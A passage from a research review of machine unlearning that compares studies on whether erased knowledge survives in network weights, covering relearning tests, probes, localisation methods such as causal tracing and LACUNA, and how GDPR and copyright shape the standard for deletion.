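Independence is the condition most likely to fail in practice. If B is correlated with the features a developer wants to keep, the middle term can be negative, and training may then preserve B because B is useful. Continued training on medicine might therefore remove an unrelated subject and keep biology, when the developer wanted the reverse. Samanta and colleagues did not test this, and they do not claim that language models behave like their networks.

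Even the contribution of length 0.0025 was not completely gone. The linear probe was almost at chance, but a more flexible probe, built from many small decision trees, still scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. An auditor who used only a linear probe would have missed this remaining signal, though it was too faint to survive random noise a tenth as large as the typical original activation, which lowered the flexible probe's score to 0.506.

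### Clauses that come back

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied two-layer networks whose weights a person can read. Each network receives a list of true-or-false variables and must output yes if they satisfy at least one clause, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Some neurons have large weights on the variables of the clauses they detect. Others cancel false signals from variables that are true but don't complete a clause. A neuron may serve several clauses, which makes it polysemantic, but the clauses remain visible in the weights.

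Kodama and colleagues erased clauses in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network further on the target clause and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The third was distillation into a new network with random weights, using only examples without the target clause. The researchers chose settings for which the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others.

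They then trained the networks again and recorded how long each took to detect 80 per cent of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause. The table gives median times for formulas whose clauses have no variables in common. (The paper calls the unit both a step and an epoch.)

| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
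| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37, with 46% of runs recovering |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14, with 83% of runs recovering |
| Distillation | 17 | No recovery within 60 | No recovery within 60 |

The last column shows that after gradient ascent or the task vector method, many networks regained a clause that was absent from the new training examples, so information about it must have remained in the weights. However, the recovery time counts only correct detections, so a network that had just become more likely to answer yes would also appear to recover.

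The weights support Kodama and colleagues' interpretation. After gradient ascent and the task vector method, the weights for the erased clause pointed in almost exactly their original direction, while after distillation they were roughly at right angles to it. Kodama and colleagues also compared the weight changes during retraining with those that would exactly undo the erasure. For the task vector networks retrained on other clauses, at least 96 per cent of the change, measured by length, lay along the line of the erasure. A random change would average about 40 per cent for a clause with four variables and 30 per cent for one with eight.

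They conclude that training on other clauses tends to reverse the erasure rather than shift the weights at random. That may be too strong, because clauses that had not been erased gave nearly the same figures. The variables in a clause have interchangeable roles, so erasure probably changes their weights by similar amounts, and any later training that moved those weights together would also score close to 100 per cent.

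Recovery was easier when clauses shared variables. In those cases, retraining on the other clauses restored the target in 83 per cent of the gradient ascent runs (median time 25) and in all the task vector runs (median time 6). Distillation was much more resistant, with about 6 per cent of runs recovering.

The distilled networks are close to being oracles, since they started from random weights and never saw an example of the target clause. They still learned it in 17 units of training. The erased networks took 7 and 10, which is evidence of leftover knowledge only because the distilled networks took longer. Without that comparison, the short times could simply mean that a small network learns a small clause quickly.

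### Probing a network that never saw the class

Nobody can read facts from the weights of a large network in this way, so researchers train probes on its activations. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed one class of photographs from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They then froze everything below the final layer and trained a new final layer on all ten classes, including the forgotten one. The table shows accuracy on that class.

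| Network | Own final layer | New final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Trained on random labels for the class | 0% | 92.5% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0% | 67.1% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% |

The result for random labels does not prove that the class was still hidden in the network, because a network retrained without that class still reached 77.4 per cent. The features it learned from the other nine classes also help to distinguish the tenth, and the new final layer learns the label from the examples it receives. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the retrained network scored higher on the missing class than the original did, at 85.2 per cent against 75.0.

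A successful probe therefore shows that the activations distinguish the class, but not that this ability came from the forgotten images. The gap between 92.5 and 77.4 per cent is reasonable evidence that unlearning with random labels left some information from those images in the network. The scores for SCRUB and gradient ascent don't provide such evidence, but when Gao and colleagues removed three classes instead of one, those two methods did score above the retrained network, by 11 and 7 points.

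The paper's better evidence comes from a different experiment that let each unlearning method change only the final layer. With most methods, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero or nearly zero, and accuracy on the other classes stayed about as high as after ordinary unlearning. Everything below the final layer was identical to the original, so the methods had certainly hidden the class rather than removed it. Yet the output scores looked as good as those of networks where unlearning could change every layer.

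Gao and colleagues explain how a final layer can do this. In a well-trained classifier, the final layer's weights for a class point towards the average activations for that class. They prove that, in an idealised version of such a network, gradient ascent would reverse the direction of the forgotten class's weights and barely change the other classes' weights. In their trained networks, the forgotten class's weights did move well out of line with its activations.

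To prevent this, they fixed each class's final weights to its average activations, so that forgetting had to happen in earlier layers. This lowered the probe's accuracy from 85.3 to 31.2 per cent with the unlearning method UNSIR. It had much less effect with random labels, where the network's own output was still correct for 80.7 per cent of the images it was meant to forget. Gao and colleagues treat a probe score below the retrained network's as an improvement on retraining. But if the retrained network is the standard, 31.2 per cent is too low and suggests that the unlearned network has lost features it could have learned from the other classes.

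### Putting the old features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used sparse autoencoders to test 12 unlearning methods on an image classifier. They found features that were active mainly on the forgotten class, such as birds. They then ran each bird photograph through both the original and the unlearned network, and set each of those features in the unlearned network to

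unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

A multiplier of 1 would copy the original value, so a multiplier of 10 far exceeds it. If the unlearned network then classified the photograph as a bird, Jang and colleagues concluded that it had suppressed the class rather than deleted it.

By this test, most methods had only suppressed the information. Networks trained on random labels went from 0 to 100 per cent accuracy on birds at all three layers tested. A method called EU-K, which resets whole layers, stayed at 0 per cent. But a network retrained without the bird photographs reached between 96 and 100 per cent, so retraining would also fail the test.

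Jang and colleagues point out that this network started from a version pretrained on a much larger image collection, and they think it inherited its bird features from there. If so, it was never an oracle for birds. A more basic problem with the test is that the edit imports the original network's response to the photograph being tested. Its success shows that the later layers can still turn bird features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned network's earlier layers still compute those features. Restoring the bias in the toy networks avoids this problem because the bias is one fixed number, which contains no information about which inputs include B.

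EU-K's result still supports the view that lasting removal requires rebuilding part of a network. After a reset, the layers that used to read the bird features no longer do, even when someone supplies the features at ten times the usual correction.

### Neurons that hide an answer

The main test in language models has been further training. In an early study, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models and found that the unlearning was fragile. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), Yang, Kim and colleagues looked inside the model for the reason.

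One method estimates how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive result means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative result means it works against the answer. Suppose two neurons add 3 and 2 to an answer's score. Unlearning could reduce both contributions to zero, or it could leave them alone and train a third neuron to contribute −5. The output would be the same, but in the second case, later training that weakened the third neuron would bring the answer back.

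Yang and colleagues made Llama 3.2 3B forget facts about celebrities with several common methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. They mostly found the second pattern, as negative contributions generally grew by more than positive ones shrank. The new negative contributions appeared mainly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which words the model connects.

They then retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten facts or on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. The test questions covered only forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. This is a better design than retraining and testing on the same facts, because the retraining data doesn't supply the answers. SSIUU, in the last row, is their own method.

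| Method | Accuracy after retraining on a tenth of the facts | Accuracy after retraining on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% |

All of these scores started at zero because Yang and colleagues kept only the questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, which makes the recovery look larger than it is. Each question has three options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed afresh after retraining would get about 33 per cent right. By that standard, gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU clearly left knowledge that a few related facts could bring back. None of the Llama results for ordinary instructions is above chance, but in Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy after gradient ascent rose to 63.6 per cent with ordinary instructions alone.

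SSIUU adds a penalty to gradient difference that discourages changes in the neurons that suppress the answer, so the method has to weaken the neurons that support it. This made forgetting more durable. On TOFU, after retraining on a tenth of the forget set, a score for how closely the answers matched the correct wording rose from 17.8 to 31.8 with SSIUU and from 19.3 to 45.4 with gradient difference. Yang and colleagues did not compare this with an oracle, so some of the remaining rise may come from learning how TOFU's answers are phrased.

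A fact can also be recovered from a model if its activations disfavour the correct answer too consistently. Yang and colleagues checked whether the activations in intermediate layers favoured the correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong one. After gradient difference, they favoured the correct answer only about 20 per cent of the time in some later layers. The rate would be near 50 per cent in a model without the knowledge, so anyone who noticed the pattern could pick the disfavoured answer and be right about 80 per cent of the time. With SSIUU, the activations favoured the correct answer close to 50 per cent of the time.

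The same excess appears in the outputs. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and NPO pushed the loss on forgotten material far above an oracle's. It also tested methods designed to restore the predictions a model made before it learned the material, and at the same level of forgetting, these ended up about twice as close to the oracle. They require a copy of the model from before it learned the material, which a developer may not have if the material was part of the original pretraining.

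### Collapse that further training reverses

Even a model that fails at almost everything may still contain most of the information it learned. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) put the language model Yi-6B through a hundred successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They used gradient ascent with different step sizes, then briefly trained each resulting model on all the forgotten texts. The original model scored 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set.

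| Step size | Forget and retain accuracy after unlearning | Forget and retain accuracy after retraining | Drift in activations before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% and 14.4% | 80.8% and 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% and 6.2% | 80.0% and 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% and 0.0% | 2.1% and 1.8% | 133 |

The middle model had lost nearly all its accuracy on both sets, yet it recovered almost completely after retraining. The retraining data contained only forgotten texts, so the model's ability on the retain set must have survived the collapse. Severe collateral damage therefore doesn't show that the target knowledge is gone. The largest step size did cause a lasting loss, but only by ruining the model.

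The recovery on the forget set is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues retrained and tested on the same texts, which would improve any model's score. One variant of NPO reached 83.8 per cent, above the original model's score, so retraining must have taught it something new. Without an oracle given the same retraining, nobody can tell how much of the rest of the recovery came from old knowledge.

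The last column gives how far each layer's average activations moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most. This measure separated the models that would recover from the one that wouldn't, although accuracy had collapsed in all of them. A developer could use it as an early warning, but not yet as proof that a fact is gone. Xu and colleagues say that thresholds between reversible and irreversible forgetting are hard to define because they depend on the method and the task.

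Developers want forgetting that lasts and spares other knowledge. Xu and colleagues found none in their main experiments, where retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored performance. They came closest with WAGLE, which restricts unlearning to the most influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forget set had fallen to 27.8 per cent, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 per cent. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to be cautious, because the retraining data for these models included none of the forgotten texts, which restore knowledge fastest. Retain accuracy had also fallen by 14 points, which is not a negligible loss.

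### Why matching outputs can hide different features

Relearning faster than an oracle is good evidence that a model kept something, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that the fact is gone. It rules out only the attacks tried, and another data set or step size might work better.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that two models can have the same output on every test and still produce different outputs after a single training step. If each model's output is a weighted sum of its features and the step changes only those weights, then, as in linear regression, training on one example changes the output for another in proportion to the dot product of their features. Two models with identical outputs may have different dot products. If two forgotten facts have a dot product of 0.1 in the oracle and 0.9 in the unlearned model,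 training on one affects the other nine times as much in the unlearned model. That could explain why Lee and colleagues' students relearned at such different speeds despite nearly identical outputs, and why training on a tenth of the celebrity facts restored so many others.

An unlearned model would therefore have to match the oracle's features too, which may require adding features as well as removing them. Dolgova and colleagues construct a simple case in which a network trained on the full data relies on a shortcut. When it is retrained without an arbitrarily small fraction of the examples, it relies mainly on a different feature that the original network never had, so deleting features alone could not turn the original into that oracle.

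In trained image classifiers, unlearning often moved the features further from those of a network retrained without the data to be forgotten. Dolgova and colleagues removed a fifth of the training images, applied eight unlearning methods and measured how much of the retrained network's feature structure was missing when the networks processed photographs of flowers. This discrepancy was 0.049 for the original network and ranged from 0.050 to 0.160 for the eight unlearned networks, so none was closer to the retrained network than the original was. With a new final layer trained to recognise flowers, the retrained network reached 90.3 per cent accuracy and the original 89.7. The network unlearned with random labels, which had the largest discrepancy, reached 75.5.

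## Whether knowing where a fact is stored helps

Many unlearning methods first look for the weights that hold the target knowledge, a step called localisation, and then change only those weights. Localisation is a different task from disentanglement, which separates features. A developer could know exactly which weights store facts about a person and still find that each is also used for other subjects. Conversely, a sparse autoencoder can separate two features in the activations without identifying the weights that produce them.

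In the first careful tests, knowing where a fact is stored did not help with editing it, even though an edit to the right weights would be expected to affect that fact and nothing else.

### Causal tracing and edit success

Causal tracing is a well-known way to locate a fact:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
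2. Add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but put the recorded activations back at a few neighbouring layers.
4. Repeat this for other layers. Those that restore most of the probability supposedly carry the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether these layers are the best ones to edit. They traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, then used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one by changing a single MLP layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful where tracing effects were stronger (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8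 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for three other editing methods, and for attempts to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely, where one might expect the fact's location to matter more. Across all the variants, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of additional variation.

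Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Because each layer adds information to what earlier layers produced, an edit in one place can override what the model stored in another. So a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2024) gives an example in which edits seemed to provide strong evidence for a location although the localisation had clearly failed.

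### Unlearning in the right and wrong neurons

Causal tracing might be bad at finding facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They worked with the fixed vectors of MLP neurons, which PISCES also edits.

1. They fine-tuned a model on the TOFU authors it should keep, which gave them an oracle.
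2. They chose 10 per cent of the vectors at random and trained only those on the authors to be forgotten.
3. They applied an unlearning method either to the same vectors or to a different random 10 per cent.

The table gives a score between 0 and 1 that rises when a model forgets more for the same loss of knowledge it should keep. DPO, in the third row, trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

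| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, right vectors | Llama 3.1 8B, other vectors | OLMo 2 7B, right vectors | OLMo 2 7B, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A test with invented phone numbers and email addresses gave almost the same result, 0.482 for the right vectors and 0.473 for the others. Training the wrong vectors even brought each MLP layer's outputs about as close to the oracle's as training the right ones did.

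This is strong evidence that location matters little for changing what a model outputs, but much weaker evidence that it matters little for removing what the model knows. When training changed only the other vectors, the right ones stayed frozen, so they kept all their information about the authors. The rest of the model must have learned to counteract them, much like the neurons that Yang and colleagues found working against a correct answer. The experiment didn't include a relearning test, which could have shown whether one kind of unlearning lasted longer than the other.

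The result also shows why claims for localisation should be tested against randomly chosen weights. In the same study, three existing localisation methods did no better than random selection. Random vectors scored 0.529 on Llama and the best localisation method scored 0.525. On OLMo, they scored 0.582 and 0.542 respectively. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compared weights chosen by a popular saliency score with an equal number of random ones in image classifiers. Both gave similar results on CIFAR-10, whether training could change 10 or 70 per cent of the weights.

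*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) restricted unlearning to the attention layers and "critical" MLP neurons. On TOFU, the resulting Llama 2 model answered 78.0 per cent of the retained questions correctly, compared with 72.3 per cent when all the MLP neurons could change. But it still answered 20.0 per cent of the questions it should have forgotten, compared with 10.3 per cent. In a smaller OLMo model, both differences were reversed. Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with unrestricted training, so any benefit might come from changing fewer neurons rather than from choosing the right ones.

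### Looking up a fact and saying it

Localisation tools may also find the wrong stage of recall. To complete "LeBron James plays the sport of", a model first seems to look up the sport in its MLP layers, which add it to the activations for the athlete's name. Other components then extract the sport and turn it into the next word. Methods that measure effects on the output may favour these extraction components, which the model uses for many facts.

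*Darkness Visible* (2026) found this kind of error in a method for locating "knowledge neurons". The method scores neurons by how strongly they influence the answer, and it picked neurons that influenced the answer without storing it. In the layer studied, eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 prompts, although the prompts had answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points.

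In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) therefore targeted the lookup stage. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations and picked the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. Then they fine-tuned only those layers so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They compared this with fine-tuning the whole model and with fine-tuning the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing. The results below are averages over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

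The lookup edits carried over much better to a different question format. On multiple-choice questions, models with these edits gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in other ways. Probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from some early layers after causal tracing edits, and recovered it least well after lookup edits.

The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the lost information came back after causal tracing edits, but only about 20 per cent after lookup edits.

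That is the best evidence here that the right location makes forgetting last, though it comes from a single task. For example, when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, relearning half of them naturally restored the other half. On a broader set of facts, relearning couldn't reverse any method's edits, so it couldn't show which method worked better. The edits also taught the models a false answer, whereas an oracle would have no answer. Since the athletes were real people from the pretraining data, no oracle was available to show how fast a model would learn their sports from scratch.

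Hase and colleagues tested only whether an edit changed the model's answer. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer survived, and results on that test differed by edit location. Both groups agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, since edits based on it often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

Two other studies support looking directly for where a fact is stored. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found individual vectors in the weights of two language models that encode specific concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) supplements causal tracing with a test that transplants weights, because a layer can take part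 in recalling a fact without being a good place to edit it. In models that handle images and text, the MLP layers chosen this way were important for selectively forgetting particular people.

### Personal data in known weights

Researchers can't validate one localisation tool by comparing it with another, because both could be wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models where the correct storage location is known. They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with data about 1,200 invented people divided into six groups.

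Each group had its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights, which excluded those in the last two blocks. Gradient masks, the technique used to divide networks during training, ensured that text about a group's members could change only that group's weights. Ordinary text could change every weight. Three groups made up the forget set and three the retain set, so a perfectly precise method would change only the 15 per cent of eligible weights assigned to the forget set.

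Five per cent was close to the minimum, because with 1 or 2 per cent the models memorised too little of the data to be useful.

To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how much, or in what direction, unlearning had changed it. They calculated the AUROC for distinguishing the forget groups' weights from all others. They tried several scoring rules and reported the most favourable one for each method.

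They tested three practical methods. SimNPO can change any weight, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex change only components that a localisation step has selected. For comparison, they also ran plain gradient difference on the true forget weights alone. The table shows the results for email addresses, with the 1-billion-parameter model first in each cell.

| Method | Parts of forgotten addresses still predicted | Localisation AUROC | Change in MMLU accuracy, in points |
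|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% and 37.1% | 0.500 and 0.500 | +0.1 and +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% and 1.6% | 0.500 and 0.500 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% and 9.8% | 0.515 and 0.512 | −1.8 and −28.8 |
| Gradient difference with true locations | 1.6% and 1.6% | 0.915 and 0.911 | −1.2 and −1.5 |

SimNPO was the best practical method in the smaller model. It removed most of the addresses it was supposed to remove and preserved all those it was supposed to preserve, but its AUROC of 0.515 was barely above chance. In the larger model, it also badly damaged general knowledge. The methods with a localisation step were no more precise, even within the components they selected.

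The method in the last row could change only the right weights, so its high AUROC follows from the design and is less informative than its results on forgetting. With the true locations, even this simple objective caused more forgetting than SimNPO and lowered MMLU scores less.

The researchers then tried to recover the forgotten data by fine-tuning each unlearned model on other people's details, which it had memorised but which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had their data leaked at least once in 200 attempts. Email addresses leaked for a large share of these people with MemFlex and AlphaEdit, for fewer with SimNPO, and for the fewest with the method that used the true locations.

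This advantage did not extend to phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, for which SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the method with true locations did. Both methods leaked licence numbers for exactly the same people, whose data may be harder to forget. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, despite an AUROC of 0.500. Imprecise unlearning can therefore survive this attack. However, the attack was fairly mild because the fine-tuning contained none of the forgotten data, and a stronger one might reveal a difference between the methods.

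### Shared neurons in LACUNA

In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues used masks that assign individual weights, rather than whole neurons, to groups. If a neuron has 2,000 incoming weights, about 100 of them will belong to each group. This suggests, though the paper does not say so, that nearly every neuron in the eligible layers could learn from all six groups and from ordinary text.

The neurons stayed shared, and nobody identified or separated any features. Training the right weights still removed the chosen data from the outputs, preserved the rest, and gave the best protection in the email test. If this reading is correct, precise removal in these models did not require each neuron to represent only one concept.

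The experiment made selective forgetting easier in other ways. The forget and retain data were in separate weights from the start, which is a kind of separation, though not of features. The two sets also always contained different types of data, such as email addresses in one and licence numbers in the other, because some methods had trouble when both contained the same type. Forgetting one person's email address while keeping another's would be a harder test of overlap.

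### Why the findings can both be true

Lee, Hwang and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the right location, while LACUNA seems to show a large one, but the two experiments measured different things. The earlier experiment compared outputs after unlearning, and training can change outputs by altering weights in many parts of a network. The email test in LACUNA measured whether the data could be recovered, which should be easier if the data remains in its original weights.

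Existing tools could then fail even though knowing the true locations would help, because they tend to find weights that influence an answer, which may not be the weights that store the fact. This explanation also fits the results of Guo and colleagues, since the lookup stage mattered most when they changed the question format or retrained the model.

Whether knowing where a fact is stored helps with unlearning still needs a direct test. In LACUNA, the method given the true locations differed from SimNPO in its objective and in how many weights it could change, as well as in where those weights were. Boglioni and colleagues report no run that restricts gradient difference to a random 15 per cent of the weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues included that kind of control but did not try to recover the removed data. A direct test would apply the same objective to the weights that store the data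 and, in a second model, to an equal number of weights that don't, then retrain both models and compare how quickly the data returned.

A fact in an ordinary model might have no compact location for even a perfect tool to find. LACUNA's data has a precise location because the researchers gave it one, and they acknowledge that knowledge may not always be very localised in normally trained networks. They suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training.

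### Locations that move

A correct map of a model may also go out of date as training continues. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) tracked the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most to particular code constructs. Within the first 4 per cent of training, the model learned to predict these constructs about as well as it ever would, but the set of neurons kept changing. The paper also cites a study of factual knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the most important 1 per cent of neurons changed between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart.

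Fine-tuning can also change which components of a model matter for a task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the important components of two language models while fine-tuning them on a task. These components changed substantially, even when the model already did the task well. Attention components changed much more than MLP components.

For arithmetic, the researchers picked the 800 most important components before fine-tuning and trained only those. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components. They then fine-tuned the whole model, identified the components that were important afterwards, and trained only those, starting again from the original model. These components clearly did better than random ones. The method isn't practical, since finding the components requires a full training run, but it suggests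 that the first selection failed partly because fine-tuning changed which components were important.

MLP components change less, so a map should be more useful for unlearning facts. Chen and colleagues found a small difference of this kind. On WMDP biology questions, accuracy fell to 26.4 per cent when they trained the located components and 28.4 per cent when they trained random ones. Training the located components also lowered the model's score on a general test slightly less. When the model had to unlearn how to continue repeated patterns, a skill that depends mainly on attention, accuracy was 4.5 per cent with the located components and 4.8 per cent with random ones.

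These studies track which components respond to a task or influence it, so they don't prove that the stored information itself moves. LACUNA doesn't test this, because after inserting the personal data the researchers fine-tuned only the last two blocks, which held none of it. Nobody has yet shown whether the data would stay in its assigned weights if the whole model were trained further.

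## How much forgetting different purposes require

LACUNA counted an email address as recovered if the unlearned model leaked it after further training. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers might call the same model a success, because its customers can't train the model and never see the address. Some disagreements about whether unlearning works are therefore about the standard of success, which depends on why someone wants the knowledge gone, who might try to recover it and what access they have.

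### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching an oracle model that was trained without a precisely specified forget set. Because training involves chance, the definition compares probabilities. One common version requires, for every set S of possible results,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ

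and the same with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that retraining produces 20 per cent of the time must occur between 18.1 and 22.1 per cent of the time after unlearning.

By this definition, most methods that researchers call unlearning don't qualify. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training a model to say "I don't know" as refusal. They also say WMDP measures suppression, because its questions don't correspond to any specific part of the training data.

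In the most persuasive example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. If the developer later has to make the model unlearn that material, the model can pass a test of its outputs by refusing the original problems. But the material may still have made it better at mathematics in general, an advantage that a model retrained without the material would lack.

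One argument for a broader meaning is that people already use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies "machine unlearning" to algorithms that suppress abilities related to biological threats. Another argument is that safety researchers often can't identify a forget set in the training data, and few could retrain a frontier model to get an oracle. Yoon and colleagues themselves accept that silence is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs.

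The argument against calling suppression "unlearning" is that the word suggests a guarantee. A regulator who reads that a company has "unlearned" someone's records may believe that the records are no longer in the model's weights. Bogen and colleagues also argue that suppression methods have little to do with unlearning and more closely resemble alignment, training a model to behave as its developers intend.

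The strict definition doesn't guarantee removal either. Yoon and colleagues allow developers to measure the distance between the two models by their behaviour. By that measure, Lee and colleagues' student model would qualify because it copied an oracle almost perfectly, even though it relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. Yoon and colleagues recommend recovery tests, but their definition doesn't require them. The definition also allows a model to keep answering if the same information appears elsewhere in the training data. That is reasonable when the aim is to remove one document, but not when the information could help someone make a weapon.

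They would accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as a compromise if each term came with an explicit guarantee and a baseline. That seems the best solution, since safety researchers could keep a familiar word without implying that they had deleted anything.

### Deleting personal data

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. How it applies to trained models is still debated, but the DSK, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024) that filtering a model's outputs does not generally count as erasure, because the data may remain available to the model. It adds that after erasure, nobody should ever be able to link the data to the person again.

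The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, set out a related test in *Opinion 28/2024*. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it through queries. Regulators must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use, including the time and money these would take. A filter helps with queries but may do nothing about direct extraction.

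The opinion allows regulators to demand different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can access. It lists several attacks to test, such as reconstructing training data. Further training isn't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive, and further training is an obvious addition for any model whose weights are public.

The most recent EU guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), is still a draft. The EDPB adopted it on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. In it, the EDPB concedes that, with current technology, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". The draft also covers sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions, that a developer has collected by accident despite precautions. If a model outputs such data, the developer should stop the output immediately, for instance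 with stronger filters, and consider unlearning in the longer term. Unlearning could become an alternative to filters or retraining if it becomes able to guarantee deletion.

The draft therefore accepts suppression as a first response. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs object to this in *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), on the firm's blog Privacy World. They argue that filters don't reduce the interference with a person's rights, because the data stays in the weights.

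Suppression has a precedent in a 2019 ruling, described by Bogen and colleagues, in which the EU's top court required Google to hide certain search results but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Privacy World replies that a search engine can verifiably remove a result for one person, but that there is no comparable way to remove information from a trained model.

Even true removal might not protect the person whose data is removed. Bogen and colleagues imagine a company that retrains a model without one individual's data but keeps data about similar people. A user then enters the individual's address and other details, and the model correctly infers something about the individual's health. Removal may be enough if the individual objected only to the use of their data without consent, but if they wanted to keep their health private, the company also has to suppress the inference.

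The right standard for deletion requests is that the knowledge must leave the weights, but this standard offers little practical help. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a request, which they can extend to 90, and a company can't retrain a large model for every person who asks or set aside part of a network for each of them in advance. A realistic policy for now would be to suppress outputs that reveal the data and delete the records from the training data so that the next model is trained without them. The company should not describe the current model as free of the data.

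### Copyright

In the United States, copyright protects how a work expresses something, not the facts or ideas in it. A model that can state facts about Harry Potter is therefore a smaller copyright problem than one that can reproduce a chapter. Muhamed and colleagues' clamping method suppressed answers about the books much more than word-for-word passages from them, which is nearly the opposite of what a developer trying to avoid copyright problems would want.

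If the complaint is about what a model produces, suppressing those outputs may be enough. Bogen and colleagues say that in the most similar past cases, courts treated intermediate copies made to generate new outputs as fair use, an exception to copyright. Courts are less likely to excuse an output that is substantially similar to the original. The paper leaves open whether a model's weights might infringe copyright. If a court decided that they did, suppressing outputs would not solve the problem, and the available remedies include destroying infringing material.

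Suppression is also hard to get right because no program can reliably determine whether two works are substantially similar. A method that blocks one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss another, and one broad enough to catch them all would probably block lawful parodies too. A filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system keeps some knowledge of Spiderman even if the model has lost it.

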